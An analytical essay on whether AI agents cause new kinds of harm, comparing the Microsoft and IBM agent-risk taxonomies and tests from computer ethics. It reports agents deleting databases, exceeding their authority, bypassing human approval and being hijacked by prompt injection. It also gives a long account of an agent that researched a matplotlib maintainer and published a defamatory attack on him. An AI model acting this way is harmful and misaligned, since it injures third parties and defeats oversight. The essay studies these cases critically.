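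*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that errors are independent by giving 19 models chains of 20 subtasks in simulated business software. The models succeeded 33 percentage points more often than their success rates on the separate subtasks would predict under that assumption. Successful runs typically needed only about 14 calls for the 20 subtasks, so agents could probably skip some of them, which may explain part of the gap.

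It is also unclear whether the risk at each step rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate, under which an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a new analysis suggested that failure rates fall as a task continues. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves behind that analysis can't show whether the rate rises or falls within a task. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than others, the average rate will still appear to fall. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide better evidence, and for some models Zhao's reanalysis of them suggests a rising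 rate, under assumptions that the data can't verify.

All of these figures measure whether an agent finishes its task, not whether it does harm. An agent can fail without hurting anyone, as it might when it gives up on a booking, and it can do harm while completing its task, as the agent that erased the experiment did.

### Can amplification start from zero?

One objection is that amplification multiplies an amount that already exists. A system that only produces text has no chance of deleting a database by itself, and multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. By this reasoning, the booking firm did something other than amplify a risk when it gave the model access to its servers. Stein's own analysis partly supports this objection, since an agent limited to reasoning tools can deceive its users but can't act.

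Defenders of the amplification view can reply to this objection that the right baseline is a chatbot together with its user, since the two could delete the database. In the hypothetical example, they commit 0.5 harmful acts for every 1,000 outputs, and the agent multiplies that number. Toner and colleagues write that the effect of a chatbot advising a hacker is "entirely mediated" by what the hacker chooses to do. Both sides can use this description, because the chatbot does nothing by itself but its advice can still lead to harm.

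The reply works well where the chatbot's user might plausibly have done the same thing, as with the administrator who runs a wrong command without reading it, but it works less well for the deletion at PocketOS. With only a chatbot to help, an employee would have had to find the access token in an unrelated file, realise what it could do and decide to use it. That is possible but very unlikely. If an agent raised the chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, it would be accurate to say that the risk had been amplified a thousandfold, but a firm that had sensibly ignored the original risk would now need a new safeguard.

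The claim that agents only amplify known harms can become impossible to refute. If agents are compared with a chatbot and a person of any skill with unlimited time, that pair can produce almost every harm that software can, so no agent could ever cause a new one. A fair test would fix the baseline in advance. Researchers could give similar people the same model and tasks, have half use it as a chatbot and half as an agent, and count the harmful acts in each group. If the chatbot group caused some of the same harm, amplification would be a good description. If it caused none over many trials while the agents did so regularly, the case for a new kind of harm would be much stronger. The result could easily differ from one harm to another.

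### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Even if each step from chatbot to agent is a difference of degree, the steps might add up to a difference in kind. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes small deviations building up over a long task into "qualitatively different, often unsafe outcomes". If there is a threshold, the best candidate is the point at which nobody can intervene any more.

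Mitchell and colleagues oppose only fully autonomous agents, which can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. At lower levels of autonomy, developers still control which code an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. As a warning, they cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

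Losing the last small chance of human intervention could matter more than earlier reductions in that chance. Suppose an agent keeps paying the same invoice, and its owner has the same chance of noticing and stopping it at each payment. The average number of payments is one divided by that chance, so it is two at 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. These are differences of degree. If the chance is zero, the payments continue until the account is empty or something other than the owner stops the agent. That is arguably a change of kind in how the harm ends, although the owner still suffers an ordinary loss of money.

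Few real systems leave no chance to stop or undo the harm, because a bank may block the payments or a backup may survive. This problem isn't unique to agents either, since a scheduled script can also run with nobody able to step in. Even when people can intervene, they may not notice that they need to. Requiring an owner to approve every payment doesn't limit the loss if the owner approves them all without looking. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing its silent defects.

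## Lists that sort agent risks into new and amplified

The answer may differ from one risk to another. Agents might leave some problems much as they were, make others more common, and cause a few that no chatbot could. On this view, the only way to find out is to judge each risk separately. Microsoft and IBM, which both build AI agents, published lists in 2025 that sort risks this way.

### How Microsoft sorted its list

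Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. In April 2025 it released a list of ways agents fail, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. To compile it, Bryan, Severi and colleagues interviewed outside agent developers and consulted teams across Microsoft. They also tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code and threat models (structured accounts of how someone could attack a system), and read research on designs that might be used later.

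They sorted the failure modes along two axes. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. Safety failures concern the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society, for example when one group of users gets worse service than another.

The second axis separates novel failure modes from existing ones. Novel failure modes are "unique to agentic AI and have not been observed in non ...". Existing ones also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or do more damage in agents.

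| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Loss of organisational knowledge; prioritisation that endangers users; harms of allocation among several users; responsible AI issues between agents | Multi-agent jailbreaks; agent impersonation; agent injection; agent compromise; poisoning of agent provisioning; manipulation of agent flow |
| **Existing** | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; user impersonation; requests too unclear for meaningful consent; insufficient transparency and accountability | Cross-domain prompt injection; memory poisoning and theft; bypass of human approval; targeted knowledge base poisoning; excessive agency; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation; compromised or malicious functions; loss of data provenance; resource exhaustion |

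Agent injection means adding a malicious agent to a group, and provisioning is the process that creates new agents. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Cross-domain prompt injection is Microsoft's term for prompt injection. Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in what an agent stores for later.

The table lists ten novel failures and 17 existing ones, but these counts don't measure how much of the risk from agents is new. Bryan and colleagues left out unchanged risks, the failures that agents simply inherit from their underlying models. They expect all six novel security failures mainly in systems with several agents, and one of the novel safety failures consists of harmful messages between agents. The booking firm has a single agent, so it could skip most of the novel entries.

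Two of the white paper's examples closely resemble that firm's accident. In one, a user discussing a record in a database table tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Bryan and colleagues class this as existing, under misinterpretation of instructions. In the other, an agent adding entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the old entries to make room. They class this one as novel because the agent put its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. Data are lost in both cases, and the label depends on how the agent went wrong, although a caption in Microsoft's announcement presents the table as showing whether "the harm" is novel.

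The test for novelty compares agents only with generative AI that isn't agentic, so a failure can count as new even if ordinary software or human staff have failed in the same way for decades. For example, a malicious agent that takes the name of a trusted one does much the same as a swindler posing as a colleague. This still counts as new because a chatbot working alone doesn't interact with other agents that could be impersonated.

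The label "unique to agentic AI" also covers systems older than today's agents, because Bryan and colleagues use a World Economic Forum definition that includes any autonomous system that senses and acts on its environment to achieve goals. The boat-racing program in CoastRunners arguably qualifies, and it also put its objective ahead of what people wanted. Researchers therefore knew of something close to the "novel" prioritisation failure years before the white paper. Bryan and colleagues explain why agents increase the risk of each existing failure, but not why each novel failure couldn't occur in a chatbot, so readers have to judge that themselves.

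### What a year of testing changed

The Red Team revised the list in June 2026, after 12 months of testing agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* calls the first version "largely forward-looking" and adds seven failure modes.

| Addition | What goes wrong | What Microsoft says of its novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tool, plugin or template from a third party contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Novel, because the attack surface did not exist before |
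| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | The first version covered compromised agents but did not separate the means from the aim |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent gains powers by claiming an identity or permissions it doesn't have | Mirrors the confused deputy problem in older software |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen that looks harmless to people carries instructions for the agent | No meaningful precedent in the first version |
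| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session biases later steps | No specific statement |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Attackers exploit the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools | The first version's entry on compromised functions predates these standards |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it is built | Chatbots leaked such details too, but the damage was mostly to reputation |

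Only the supply chain entry is described as "novel". Microsoft argues that this attack surface, meaning the set of points where an attacker can reach a system, appeared when agents began to read tool descriptions written in ordinary language by third parties. Someone who tampers with a conventional software component has to deliver malicious code, but an attack on an agent can use a sentence in a tool description, which a scanner for malicious code may miss.

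The entry on trust between agents resembles an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the classic example, a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected folder that also held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some of its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Among agents, the deputy could be a coordinating agent that grants access because another agent falsely claims to be entitled to it. According to Microsoft, the main difference is that natural language causes the confusion in agents, while in traditional software the cause was system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system.

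But supply chain attacks also have a long history, and the change there too is that attackers can now use natural language where they previously used code. Microsoft calls one entry novel and says the other mirrors an old problem, but the difference seems to come mostly from how broadly it describes each. A supply chain attack sounds familiar when described as a harmful component from a supplier, and new when described as a tool description containing instructions for the agent. Some of Microsoft's own evidence fits the familiar description better. The OpenClaw marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which stole login details while posing as trading bots, much as ordinary malware does.

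The remark about visual attacks uses yet another baseline, the 2025 list. Saying that a failure has no precedent in that list is a much weaker claim than saying it has no precedent anywhere. Microsoft also acknowledges that agents working through a graphical interface expose models to attack patterns previously aimed at people.

Testers most often exploited failures that the 2025 version had classed as existing rather than novel. The most common was bypassing human approval. Users tired of repeated requests and stopped checking them, or a series of small steps did damage although no single step clearly called for review. Prompt injection through outside content and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination. Bryan and colleagues had called prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, even though they classed it as existing, and the tests support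 that judgement.

This is good evidence that novelty is a poor guide to what a firm should fix first, but weaker evidence that agents only amplify old problems. Testers choose which attacks to try and may favour familiar methods. The announcement gives no counts and doesn't report how many of the tested systems had several agents, which most of the novel failures require. Tests like these are also better at finding successful attacks than slow effects such as loss of knowledge. However, two of the 2026 additions featured prominently. Session contamination was highly effective, and disclosure of an agent's design helped with many of the most damaging attacks.

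The attacks could also combine into a chain that a chatbot alone couldn't complete, even if every step was familiar. In several tests, an outside input led to outcomes such as stolen data or access to further systems, and no one did anything after starting the agent.

### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a broader catalogue, covering risks from problems in training data to effects on society. Companies use it to decide which AI risks they need to manage. The July 2025 version, *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), has 22 entries on agents. IBM tags five as specific to agentic AI and 17 as amplified by it.

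| Tag | Risks |
|---|---|
| **Specific to agentic AI** | Function calling hallucination; attacks on agents' external resources; redundant actions; sharing confidential information, personal information or intellectual property with tools; reproducibility |
| **Amplified by agentic AI** | Misaligned actions; discriminatory actions; introducing data bias; over- or under-reliance; unauthorised use; exploiting trust mismatch; sharing confidential information, personal information or intellectual property with users; unexplainable and untraceable actions; lack of transparency; incomplete evaluation; accountability; compliance; mitigation and maintenance; impact on jobs, human dignity, human agency and the environment |

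IBM's *AI agents*, a white paper published by the company's AI Ethics Board in March 2025, gives reasons for most of these tags. It classes leaking confidential information to a user as an amplified risk and leaking it to a tool or another agent as a new one, yet it gives the same reason for both, the agent's "multi-component nature with the ability to perform actions". The labels probably differ because a chatbot could already reveal a secret to its user but had no tools to reveal it to. This distinction makes sense if agents are being compared with chatbots.

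The "new" label fits less well when agents are compared with other software. IBM's only reason for calling redundant actions new is that agents can take actions. In the extreme case, an agent repeats the same steps without making progress. A chatbot can't do that with a company's servers, but ordinary programs have long gotten stuck in endless loops.

The labels have also changed. In the March white paper, IBM counted six risks and challenges as new, including the bias that an agent can introduce by editing a database that others then rely on. IBM called this bias new because a specific action causes it. By July, IBM had relabelled the risk as amplified, leaving the five new ones in the table. IBM's *AI for business*, an e-book that promotes the company's governance software, also lists data bias as new. On the same page, it lists traceability as a new challenge and untraceable actions as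 an amplified risk. These labels seem inconsistent, unless IBM means different things by the two terms.

### How a new risk becomes part of the baseline

IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025) used the same kinds of labels in February 2025, before it had any entries for agents. It divided risks into traditional ones, ones amplified by generative AI and ones specific to generative AI. The baseline was older AI, such as models that predict a score or sort items into categories. In the slides *Agentic AI*, Dalen (2025), an IBM executive, put the number of amplified and new risks from generative AI at 50.

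IBM started from those risks when it turned to agents. The March white paper includes a risk only if it is new compared with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, or if it amplifies a risk they already pose. Comparing the two sets of tags shows how the baseline changed.

| Problem | Generative AI compared with older models | Agents compared with generative AI |
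|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Prompt injection attack: specific | Exploit trust mismatch: amplified |
| False output | Hallucination: specific | Function calling hallucination: specific |
| Too much or too little trust | Over- or under-reliance: amplified | Over- or under-reliance on AI agents: amplified |
| Job losses | Impact on jobs: amplified | AI agents' impact on jobs: amplified |
| Poor documentation | Lack of model transparency: traditional | Lack of AI agent transparency: amplified |

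Prompt injection is the clearest example of how a risk's label depends on what agents are compared with. IBM's February list presents it as a new risk of generative AI. In the lists for agents, Microsoft calls it existing, and IBM classifies injection attacks that cross a trust boundary as amplified. The problem was still recent, because it depends on models that follow instructions in ordinary language. Someone who cites Microsoft's test results as proof that agents have old problems is therefore using "old" to mean "known from chatbots".

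The February list tags plagiarism by students and the spreading of disinformation as specific to generative AI. "Specific" distinguishes generative AI from systems such as a model that predicts house prices, which can't write essays or false stories. It doesn't mean the harms are new, since students copied essays and governments spread lies long before generative AI.

Moving the baseline helps identify risks that existing checks miss. IBM had built toolkits to test older models for problems such as unfairness and privacy loss, but Bagehorn and colleagues explain that these did not initially cover the risks specific to generative models. The tags showed those gaps, and they can do the same for a bank that already manages its chatbots and is now adding agents. But if a firm's first AI system is an agent, prompt injection is as new to that firm as any risk tagged "specific to agentic AI".

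Moving the baseline also hides cumulative growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generative AI tripled the number of mistakes people made by trusting AI too much, and agents then doubled that number. People would be making six times as many of these mistakes as they did with older models, but each step would be labeled "amplified", just as it would if it had added only 1%.

### Bias, misread instructions and loss of human control

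The two lists often classify the same problem differently. On bias, Microsoft's white paper lists bias amplification as existing and harms of allocation as novel. In bias amplification, a user repeatedly expresses prejudiced views, and the agent stores them and eventually repeats them back. The paper's example of a harm of allocation is an agent that manages calendars for staff around the world. The agent has no rules about whose time matters, and it favours people in the United States at the expense of everyone else's working hours.

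IBM would presumably put the calendar example under discriminatory actions, which it tags as amplified. That label is easier to defend than Microsoft's, because the March 2025 version of the Atlas by Bagehorn and colleagues already listed decision bias, in which a model's decisions unfairly favour one group, as a traditional risk. Microsoft's entry is novel only in that chatbots don't usually manage people's calendars.

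Microsoft classes misread instructions as an existing failure, as in the example of the agent that deleted a table when its user meant a record. IBM has no separate entry for them. They might fall under misaligned actions, which IBM classes as amplified. But IBM's entry on function calling hallucination covers calls to the wrong function, and the agent that deleted the table arguably made such a call. The same accident could therefore be an existing failure in Microsoft's list and specific to agents in IBM's.

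Microsoft's list has no entry for loss of human control. The closest entries are bypass of human approval, excessive agency and unclear requests for consent, all of which Microsoft classifies as existing risks. In its example of excessive agency, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has full access to the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and processes the dismissal without asking.

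The e-book and Dalen's slides both list "unsupervised autonomy" as a new risk of agents. The nearest entry in IBM's Atlas, *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025), describes decisions and control shifting from people to machines and is tagged as amplified. The July version of the Atlas repeats almost the same text in a second entry, tagged "amplified by generative AI". This may be an editing mistake, because the March version of that second entry was about people making choices based on false information.

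Both lists mostly classify loss of control as a familiar risk, while Chan and colleagues saw a form of it as their best candidate for a new harm. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because they describe different losses of control. Microsoft's entries concern people who lose control of a particular system, and a manager could regain control by restricting the agent's access. Chan and colleagues worried about whole societies losing power to systems that no group controls. A list designed to help companies check their own products could easily leave out that risk.

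### Two doubtful placements

IBM tags function calling hallucination as specific to agentic AI, which is debatable. In the tag's favour, a chatbot without tools can't choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong values. The remedies also differ. Software can check a call against a list of permitted tools and values before the call runs, but no comparable list exists for checking everything a chatbot might say about history.

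But the model also generates tool calls, in a format that another program can execute. Making up an account number for a payment is the same fault as making up a quotation for an essay, because in both cases the model has produced something plausible and wrong. The Atlas already had entries for hallucination and harmful code generation, both specific to generative AI. Microsoft keeps hallucinations in the existing category even when they lead to physical damage. Its example is an agent that gets a material's melting point wrong and ruins laboratory equipment by overheating it.

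"Amplified" describes the error better, since a model that made fewer things up would probably make fewer wrong calls, but "specific" may be more useful to whoever has to prevent the damage. The booking firm would gain little from learning that its agent's command was a kind of hallucination, while a filter blocking deletions on the live database would have saved its records.

Microsoft classifies the loss of organisational knowledge as a novel risk, which is doubtful. In its example, an organisation hands its financial record-keeping to an agent and then loses access when the provider goes out of business, leaving nobody on the staff who knows how to produce the accounts. This is arguably new because an agent can do the whole job for years, while someone who uses a chatbot still does part of the work and keeps some understanding of it. If agents also attend meetings and deal with one another,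 staff may lose their working relationships as well as their skills.

But Bryan and colleagues describe the entry as "a subset of overreliance", which IBM considers a risk amplified by both generative AI and agents. IBM also lists students using AI to bypass learning, a loss of knowledge that involves no agent, as a risk specific to generative AI. Companies lost skills by outsourcing work long before either technology existed, and the example would be nearly as plausible if the provider were an accounting firm that went bankrupt.

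The entry as written probably belongs with the existing failures under Microsoft's own test. A narrower version, limited to methods that an agent devised and nobody recorded, might still count as new. When an accounting firm closes, its clients can hire a former employee who remembers how to prepare their books, but there may be no such person if an agent devised the method.

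## Whether the novelty lies in the cause or in the harm

If a firm can't produce its accounts because the only agent that could do so is gone, the harm is familiar but its cause is unusual. The same is true of several doubtful entries in Microsoft's and IBM's lists, which suggests that agents may add new causes of harm without adding new harms. Lists that separate causes from harms make it possible to check this by looking at the harms alone.

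### Two lists that separate causes from harms

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a set of small language models that check the record of an agent's work for unsafe actions. Each step in the record consists of an action and what the agent observed afterwards. The models check every step, because an agent can leak a file halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless message. A verdict of "unsafe" alone wouldn't help much with repairs, so the models also identify the three links of the booking firm's chain: where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what damage could follow.

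| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| **Risk source** | *From the user:* malicious instructions or jailbreaks; direct prompt injection. *From the surroundings:* indirect prompt injection; unreliable information. *From tools:* tampered tool descriptions; malicious tools; corrupted tool results. *From inside:* failures of the agent or its model |
| **Failure mode** | *In behaviour:* unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning or reasoning; improper tool use; insecure interaction or execution; departure from procedure, or inaction; wasteful execution. *In output:* harmful or offensive content; instructions for harmful or illegal activity; malicious code; unauthorised disclosure; inaccurate or misleading information |
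| **Real-world harm** | Privacy and confidentiality; financial and economic; security and system integrity; physical and health; psychological and emotional; reputational and interpersonal; information ecosystem and society; public services and resources; fairness and allocation; function and opportunity |

*AgentDoG* criticises earlier lists for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as if they were alternatives, when an attacker can use the first to get the second. But its own treatment of unauthorised access is inconsistent. The introduction classes it as a harm, and the next section classes it as a way an agent behaves. The paper's dimensions also overlap, although it calls them "orthogonal". Flawed reasoning appears as both a source and a failure mode, and it is hard to disclose private information without causing a privacy harm.

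None of the ten categories in *AgentDoG*'s list of harms is peculiar to agents. Many of the definitions begin with a phrase like "agent behaviors that", but they would still make sense if the agent were an employee, a burglar or a badly written program. People lost money, privacy, health and reputation long before agents existed. The Morris worm did the kind of damage covered by "security and system integrity" in 1988. "Function and opportunity" covers poor work and missed chances, which a bad builder can also cause. *AgentDoG*'s example of a novel agentic risk, unauthorised tool use, isn't on the list of harms and belongs with the failure modes.

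This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the categories are so broad that almost any harm would fit one of them, including a new one. If agents caused a kind of loss that nobody had seen before, a developer could file it under "financial" or "society". The last category is also explicitly for harms that the others miss.

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has a list that starts from the other end. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which derives risks from three kinds of element:

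- **Components** are the parts of a single agent: the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory.
- **Design** is how someone has put the system together, including the links between agents, their roles and access rights, and the monitoring.
- **Capabilities** are what the system can do by itself. The framework has 13, from planning and delegating to other agents, through making payments and publishing official statements, to running code and managing files.

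Khoo and colleagues analyze capabilities rather than tools because an agent's tools are a poor guide to what it can do. Several search tools give it the same capability, while a single connection to GitHub gives it many. Under the framework, a risk must start from one of these elements, involve one of three failures (the agent goes wrong, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions), and lead to at least one of nine hazards. In one of their examples, an agent that can manage data overwhelms a database with repeated queries, which threatens the application and the infrastructure it runs on.

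Pairing 20 elements with three failures gives 60 combinations to consider. Some make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep risks supported by research or industry cases.

Four of the nine hazards are damage to data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access controls. The other five are illegal activities, discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, threats to users' safety, and misrepresentation. All nine can occur without an agent. When the booking firm replaced its chatbot with an agent, it would have added several capabilities to its assessment, but the list of hazards would have stayed the same. This may explain why Khoo and colleagues write of "novel risks" while listing familiar hazards. In their scheme, a risk is a combination of parts, the last of which is the hazard, so a risk can be new even when its hazard is familiar.

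Both frameworks are consistent with the view that agents bring new causes of old harms, but neither tests it. They were designed to find and prevent harm, which doesn't require knowing whether the harm is new.

### Four tests for a distinctly agentic harm

People who call a harm distinctly agentic seldom say what would qualify. Four tests seem worth trying:

1. The harm could not occur without an agent.
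2. It has no adequate analogue in earlier technology or in human conduct.
3. Explaining it requires the system's pursuit of a goal.
4. It wrongs someone in a way that no earlier category names.

Philosophers once had much the same argument about computers. Maner's *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996) tried to show that some ethical problems are unique to computers. Such a problem had to involve computers essentially, exploit some property that only computers have, and be one that would not otherwise have arisen. Maner had earlier thought that problems computers merely aggravate also deserved special status, but he had changed his mind by 1996. People who would exclude "amplified" risks from the list of agentic harms are taking his later position.

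Maner looked for analogies and tried to rule them out. A satisfactory analogy had to involve a machine other than a computer, and people's moral judgements about it had to carry over readily to the computer case. One of his cases was a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer counted the days since the start of 1900 in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system broke down. Maner rejected the comparison with a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and goes back to zero, because the car's engine and brakes keep working when that happens.

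Another case was theft in tiny slices. A bank programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts makes $6,000 a year, and no customer loses enough to care. Maner compared this with a heating-oil distributor who gives every customer a cup too little, and concluded that the distributor's scheme would hardly be worth the trouble. Coin clipping is a better comparison. For centuries people cut slivers of silver from the edges of coins and then spent the coins at face value. Maner's rule arguably excludes this example, because the analogy has to involve a machine and clipping takes only a pair of shears. If analogies to human conduct are allowed, slicing bank accounts looks like an old kind of theft that computers made easier.

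The philosopher Herman Tavani objected in 2002 that a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical problems. Course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, illustrate the dispute with the case of Megan Meier, an American teenager who died after being bullied online. Some people would say that bullying is bullying, while others would point out how easy this bullying was and that the bullies could stay anonymous.

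Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle position, describing these problems as new species of traditional moral issues. The general kind, such as privacy or property, is familiar, but the technology adds a feature that makes the old rules hard to apply. Patents and copyright existed before software, but a program was partly like a text and partly like a machine, so lawyers and judges had to decide what it was before they could say how someone might own it. Johnson also distinguished acts that computers make possible, such as releasing a virus while sitting alone in a room, from acts they only make easier, such as keeping a record of every sale.

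Her account implies that hardly anything could pass the fourth test. She argued that people recognise something as a moral problem because it connects with a moral idea they already have, such as lying or killing. *Foundational issues in information ethics* describes an even stricter thesis, that some acts involving computers have ethical qualities that no other kind of act has. Since words like "permissible" and "obligatory" are supposed to cover every act, it's hard to imagine what such a quality would be.

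The third test resembles a condition in more recent work. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, sets four conditions under which a system's mix of agent-like properties helps to explain a harm:

- The victim suffers harm by acting against their own considered goals while dealing with the system.
- The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on their doing so.
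- Without its agent-like properties, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.
- The same is true if the victim had recognised the system as an agent.

Crook applies these conditions to compulsive video watching. A recommender trained to maximise viewing time adapts to each viewer and learns what keeps them watching. But it has no body and acts only when somebody uses the site, so people are less wary of it than they would be of a pushy salesman. Crook admits that the evidence for the last condition is only suggestive. The "as if" in the second condition is useful because it avoids the question of whether the software really wants anything. It also lets a video recommender qualify, although it isn't an AI agent.

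All four tests have a strict reading and a loose one.

| Test | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Could not occur without an agent | No harm of that kind could. This excludes theft, defamation and lost data, which people can cause unaided | This particular event would not have happened. A hit-and-run passes as a distinctly automotive harm |
| No adequate analogue | Human conduct counts. This excludes nearly everything an employee could do, on purpose or by mistake | Only earlier machines count. Theft in tiny slices passes as a distinctly computer crime |
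| Goal pursuit needed to explain it | The goal must explain the harm better than imitation, chance or somebody's orders do. Most cases lack the records to show this | The system behaves as if it had a goal. A video recommender passes |
| No earlier category names the wrong | The wrong needs a new moral concept. On Johnson's account, hardly anything could pass | The wrong needs a new label. "Cyberbullying" passes |

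Almost no harm counts as new under the strict readings, while every new tool would count as causing a distinct kind of harm under the loose ones. A real case may show whether a useful reading lies between them.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, which people download around 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that this was routine, because the project requires a person who understands the code to stand behind each contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent doing it.

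The agent looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The post called him prejudiced and hypocritical, blamed the rejection on insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the agent had answered the rejection with a link to the post. A second post listed lessons, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

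The agent's post persuaded some strangers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link directly to its blog. The fraction is his own impression, so it's a rough guide at best.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, called the project a kind of social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and the operator had switched it between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it was doing.

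The operator said they supervised the agent only through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator had told it to blog frequently, but denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Once the complaints started, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted.

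The operator also released the file that set out the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that the file shows no sign of a conventional jailbreak. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when two of the more combative lines had appeared or changed.

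Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. He bases this partly on the agent's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack was published eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, since the operator could still have sent an order before the attack was published. The operator also has an obvious reason to play down their part, and nobody can verify an anonymous statement. On the other hand, the agent attacked nobody else and then apologised, which would be odd if a troll were using it.

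### The attack under each test

The attack fails the first test on a strict reading, because people have always defamed and harassed one another, but passes on a loose reading, because without this agent there would almost certainly have been no post. A person could have attacked someone so obscure over such a small matter, but would have needed a grudge and a few free hours. Shambaugh argues that people used to reserve targeted defamation of this intensity for public figures, and that one person with a hundred agents could now do to thousands what a single bad actor could previously do to a few. Because that argument is about effort and scale, it makes the attack an amplified harm.

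Maner's restriction to machines would help the attack pass the second test, because spam programs had posted abuse for years but worked from templates and did not study their targets. If human conduct counts, a close analogue is the junior programmer who writes a bitter post about a maintainer for turning down a contribution. Judgements about the injury carry over easily from that case, since it is unfair for anyone, human or machine, to call someone a bigot based on invented facts.

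Judgements about blame carry over much less well. People might tell the junior programmer to grow up, accept an apology, or refuse to work with them again. It isn't clear what any of these responses would achieve with an agent whose personality is in an editable file. For blame, a dog that bites a visitor is a closer comparison, because no person chose the bite and the neighbours want to know why the owner had let go of the lead. But a dog can't accuse the visitor of anything, so the case still needs the programmer as an analogy for the injury.

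The result of the third test depends on why the agent published the post. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to get its code into widely used software by bullying him. If so, its goal is essential to the explanation, because it targeted him for being in its way. But the agent also had orders to blog often and a personality file that favoured strong opinions, and its models had presumably learned from many angry posts about gatekeepers online. It may have written the post because such a character usually responds to rejection with anger, whether or not the post would get the code accepted.

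An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give two groups of agents this personality and the same rejection, but instruct only the first group to get its change accepted. If the second group attacked the maintainer just as often, imitation would be the better explanation. Reproducing the original agent exactly would require the operator to identify the model that wrote the post and recover the personality file as it stood that day.

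The case doesn't meet all of Crook's conditions. Shambaugh did not come to harm by acting against his own goals. He did what he meant to do, and the attack followed. He also knew he was dealing with an agent, which made the post easier to bear because he didn't have to worry about an obsessive stranger who might want to hurt him physically. Crook's conditions suit systems that draw people into harming themselves. Only the third, that the harm depended on the system's agent-like properties, plausibly explains anything here.

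Finally, the injury already has several names, including defamation and harassment. It falls under reputational and interpersonal harm in *AgentDoG*'s list. It is harder to place in the ARC framework, where the personal safety hazard mainly concerns users. Shambaugh wasn't a user, so his case would probably go under misrepresentation. If a missing category were enough to make a harm new, this one would be new under the ARC framework but not under *AgentDoG*. The fourth test therefore has to refer to existing moral and legal ideas rather than to the categories in a particular list.

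### An attack that nobody chose

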